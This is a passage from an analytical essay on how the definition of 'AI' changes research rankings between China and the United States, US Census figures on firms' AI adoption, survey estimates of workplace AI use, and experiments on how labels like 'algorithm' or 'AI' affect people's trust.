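CSET's model applies something like Wang's dictionary definition, that AI is whatever AI researchers do. Murdick and colleagues report that it scored 68 per cent better on average than the other two on a standard measure of accuracy. However, the test papers came from the same online repository as the labels used to train the model. The comparison shows that the model reproduces the repository authors' idea of AI better than keywords do, and someone who distrusts their labels has no reason to prefer it.

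Which papers are counted as AI can change which country appears to lead. Using its own model, CSET found that China overtook the United States in 2018 in its share of the most-cited one per cent of AI papers. By the same measure, China moved ahead in computer vision in 2017 and in robotics in 2019, but had not done so in language processing by the end of the data.

A definition that takes in more vision papers will therefore favour China. Suppose, with invented figures, that China has 40 per cent of the top vision papers and the United States 30, while in language processing China has 25 and the United States 40. If vision makes up 70 per cent of the papers counted as AI and language processing the rest, China leads by 35.5 per cent to 33. If vision makes up half, the United States leads by 35 per cent to 32.5, even though each country's share of each field is unchanged.

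The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, had projected that China would not overtake the United States until 2025. It would be easy to blame the seven-year difference on the definition, but Murdick and colleagues give three possible reasons for it:

- **Which papers count as AI.** The Allen Institute used the "artificial intelligence" category of a large database, Microsoft Academic Graph. Its selection and CSET's overlapped by only 29 per cent.
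- **Which country a paper belongs to.** The Allen Institute inferred this from the names and websites of authors' institutions and the language of their articles. CSET looked up where the institutions were, and got a different answer for 10 per cent of the articles.
- **Which papers are in the top one per cent.** CSET combined citation counts from three databases and kept every paper that tied for the last place. The Allen Institute used one database and didn't say how it handled ties.

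Only one of the three concerns the meaning of "AI", and Murdick and colleagues don't estimate how many of the seven years it explains. The other choices can matter a good deal. When they kept their own definition but switched databases, the dates on which one region overtook another moved by one to three years. The Allen Institute was also making a forecast, which depends on how the trend is extended, while CSET was describing past years. To isolate the effect of the definition, someone would have to repeat CSET's analysis with the Allen Institute's selection of papers and change nothing else.

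### What counts as using AI

The main American figures on how many firms use AI come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), which goes to 1.2 million businesses in rotation. The bureau's *BTOS Core Questionnaire V4* asked businesses whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 the bureau replaced that phrase with "in any of its business functions".

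The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that measured AI use rose from about 10 per cent of firms to 17 per cent. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that it then stayed between 17 and 20 per cent until May 2026. One would expect a change in the question to produce a sudden jump like this, followed by a plateau.

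The new wording widened "use", so a company whose marketing department wrote advertisements with a chatbot could now answer yes. The bureau did not change what it meant by AI. Both versions give machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. The new questionnaire also has a footnote, which the bureau dates to October 2023, defining AI as systems that can perform "tasks normally requiring human intelligence".

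The effect of the new wording varied by industry. Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, puts the increase at 7.5 percentage points in manufacturing and 10.6 in professional services, which include law, accounting and consulting. The proportional increase was larger in manufacturing, at 159 per cent compared with 47 per cent in professional services. A consultant who uses AI to analyse a client's accounts is producing a service, so the old question already covered that use. It did not cover a furniture maker who uses AI for the firm's own accounts, because that is not part of making furniture. Allen's figures imply that professional firms were nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI under the old wording, and less than three times as likely under the new one.

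Respondents can hardly be applying the footnote's broad definition literally. It lists decision-making as an example of what AI does, and a spam filter decides which messages a person should see. Nearly every business with an email account has a spam filter, so if managers had gone by the definition, far more than 17 per cent would presumably have answered yes. They seem to be answering about whatever they ordinarily call AI, and that can change while the questionnaire stays the same.

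European statisticians leave less to the respondent's judgment by listing eight technologies, including speech recognition and image recognition, and asking whether the firm uses any of them for any purpose. European firms are on average five times as likely to use AI for some purpose as to use it for production. In early 2025, 7 per cent of American firms used AI in production. The St. Louis Fed's economists applied the European pattern to that figure and estimated that 34 per cent would be using AI for some purpose.

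The new American question produced a figure only half that. Leaving out the smallest firms, as the European survey does, makes little difference. The economists suspect that the list of technologies is part of the reason, because it reminds people of software they wouldn't have thought of as AI. More detailed questions about technologies and business functions produced higher rates in two special editions of the American survey, which supports their suspicion. But the estimate of 34 per cent also depends on the unproven assumption that American firms spread AI across their departments in the same proportions as European ones.

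### Eighteen, forty-one or seventy-eight per cent

Other surveys from the end of 2025 produced figures that look impossible to reconcile. Allen puts them side by side.

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Businesses | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
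| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Workers whose firm uses AI | 78% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Workers whose firm uses large language models | 54% |

Most of the spread comes from what the surveys count. If nine firms have 5 employees each, a tenth has 155, and only the tenth uses AI, then 10 per cent of firms use AI but 78 per cent of workers are employed by a firm that does. If half the tenth firm's staff use AI themselves, 39 per cent of workers use it. The American economy is similarly lopsided, with firms of at least 250 employees making up 0.9 per cent of all firms but providing 56 per cent of the jobs. These firms are also the most likely to use AI.

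Allen mentions some smaller influences. About a tenth of people answering for a business say they don't know whether it uses AI, and executives may feel pressure to say that theirs does.

The last two rows of the table come closest to isolating the effect of how "AI" is defined, because both figures come from the same survey in the same month and are weighted by employment. Counting only large language models lowers the figure by 24 points. Someone who reserves "AI" for general-purpose systems would presumably use the lower figure and conclude that nearly half of American workers had an employer that didn't use AI, rather than fewer than a quarter.

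Allen also cites a comparison of sixteen earlier surveys, whose estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5 to 40 per cent. A figure for "AI adoption" therefore means little without the question asked, the unit counted and the date.

### What the public takes the term to mean

Pollsters often tell people what AI is before asking for their opinion. In a June 2025 questionnaire, Pew Research Center (2025) described AI programs in terms of what "humans typically do", such as recognizing speech or pictures, and then asked how people felt about their growing use. This explanation makes the answers easier to compare, but we can't tell from them what respondents would have understood by "AI" without it. Højer and colleagues note that in another survey, of experts and the American public, Pew didn't ask anyone how they define AI.

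Krafft and colleagues describe a British survey, published in 2019 by Stephen Cave and two colleagues, that did ask people what AI was. In a nationally representative sample, 85 per cent had heard of AI. Among 622 people who described it, 261 mentioned computers doing things like deciding, learning or thinking, which is close to the cognitive-labour criterion. Another 155, a quarter of the 622, treated AI as another word for robots. Someone who thinks of AI this way might include the welding robot and leave out the spam filter, the reverse of what the criterion implies.

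More recently, after the release of ChatGPT, *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, 2025) reported over 12,000 responses from a representative sample of Americans, collected over twelve months, and identified twenty common metaphors for AI. Over the year, people came to see AI as 34 per cent more human-like and 41 per cent warmer. They may have changed their minds about the same machines, or they may have started thinking of different ones, such as a chatbot instead of a factory robot. We can't tell which from the metaphors. Showing members of the public a list of devices, as Krafft and colleagues did with researchers, would be a better way to find out.

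### One system under several names

Experimenters have also tested whether a system's label changes what people think of it. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues tested ten terms researchers use for systems that make or support decisions. Each of 397 participants, mostly British, saw one term and rated what it referred to.

People thought "artificial intelligence" more complex than an "automated system", a "decision support system" or a "computer". They also thought it more human-like than most of the alternatives. They rated it more capable than an "algorithm" or "machine learning", but about as capable as a "computer" or a "computer program". When participants judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness, the label made no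 significant difference. Langer and colleagues suggest that when people compare a machine with a human, they may think of the machine only as "not a human".

Since this experiment gave no description of a system, participants may have imagined different things. A second experiment, with 622 people, avoided this problem by describing the system in a short story and changing only the term. In one version, the system rated customer-service staff from recordings of their calls. In the other, it told a factory worker which machine part to check. Overall, people trusted an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence" and thought its decisions were fairer. So the label that suggests greater ability can also lower trust, which complicates the view that companies say "AI" because it always impresses people.

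The stories came from an earlier experiment by Min Kyung Lee, who found that people trusted an algorithm about as much as a human manager to assign work. Langer and colleagues got the same result when the story used "computer program" or "robot". With "artificial intelligence" and three other terms, people trusted the system significantly less than the manager. They conclude that the choice of term could decide whether a study confirms Lee's finding. That may be right, but one of the three other terms was "algorithm", the word Lee had used, so terminology can't explain why the two studies got different results for that word. The difference may be due to chance, since only about 45 people read this story with each term.

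Later experiments give no simple ranking of labels either. In two studies reported in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (2026), Chacon, Montecino and colleagues found that people preferred a system called an "algorithm" to one called a "chatbot". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tested the wording of whole articles instead of single labels. Participants gave their views on AI before and after reading a packet of articles about language models or recommendation systems, written in either human-like or plain language. The human-like wording did not substantially change their views. Inie and colleagues had found much the same for trust in invented products.

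A label may matter more once a system has made an error. *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* (Candrian and Scherer, 2023) reports three studies in which people reacted more favourably to a system's error if they had read that it was "AI" than if they had read that it was "algorithmic". But the AI was also described as self-learning, and the algorithmic system as following fixed rules. Candrian and Scherer suggest that people expect a rule-based system to repeat a mistake and think a learning system might not.

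That belief is reasonable given how the systems were described, so the result doesn't show that the label "AI" has any effect by itself. Candrian and Scherer advise companies whose software doesn't qualify as AI to explain the error instead of calling the software AI. Whether software qualifies depends on the definition, and theirs requires learning. Under Guest's definition, both systems would be AI, and a company would have to tell its customers separately which of them can learn from a mistake.
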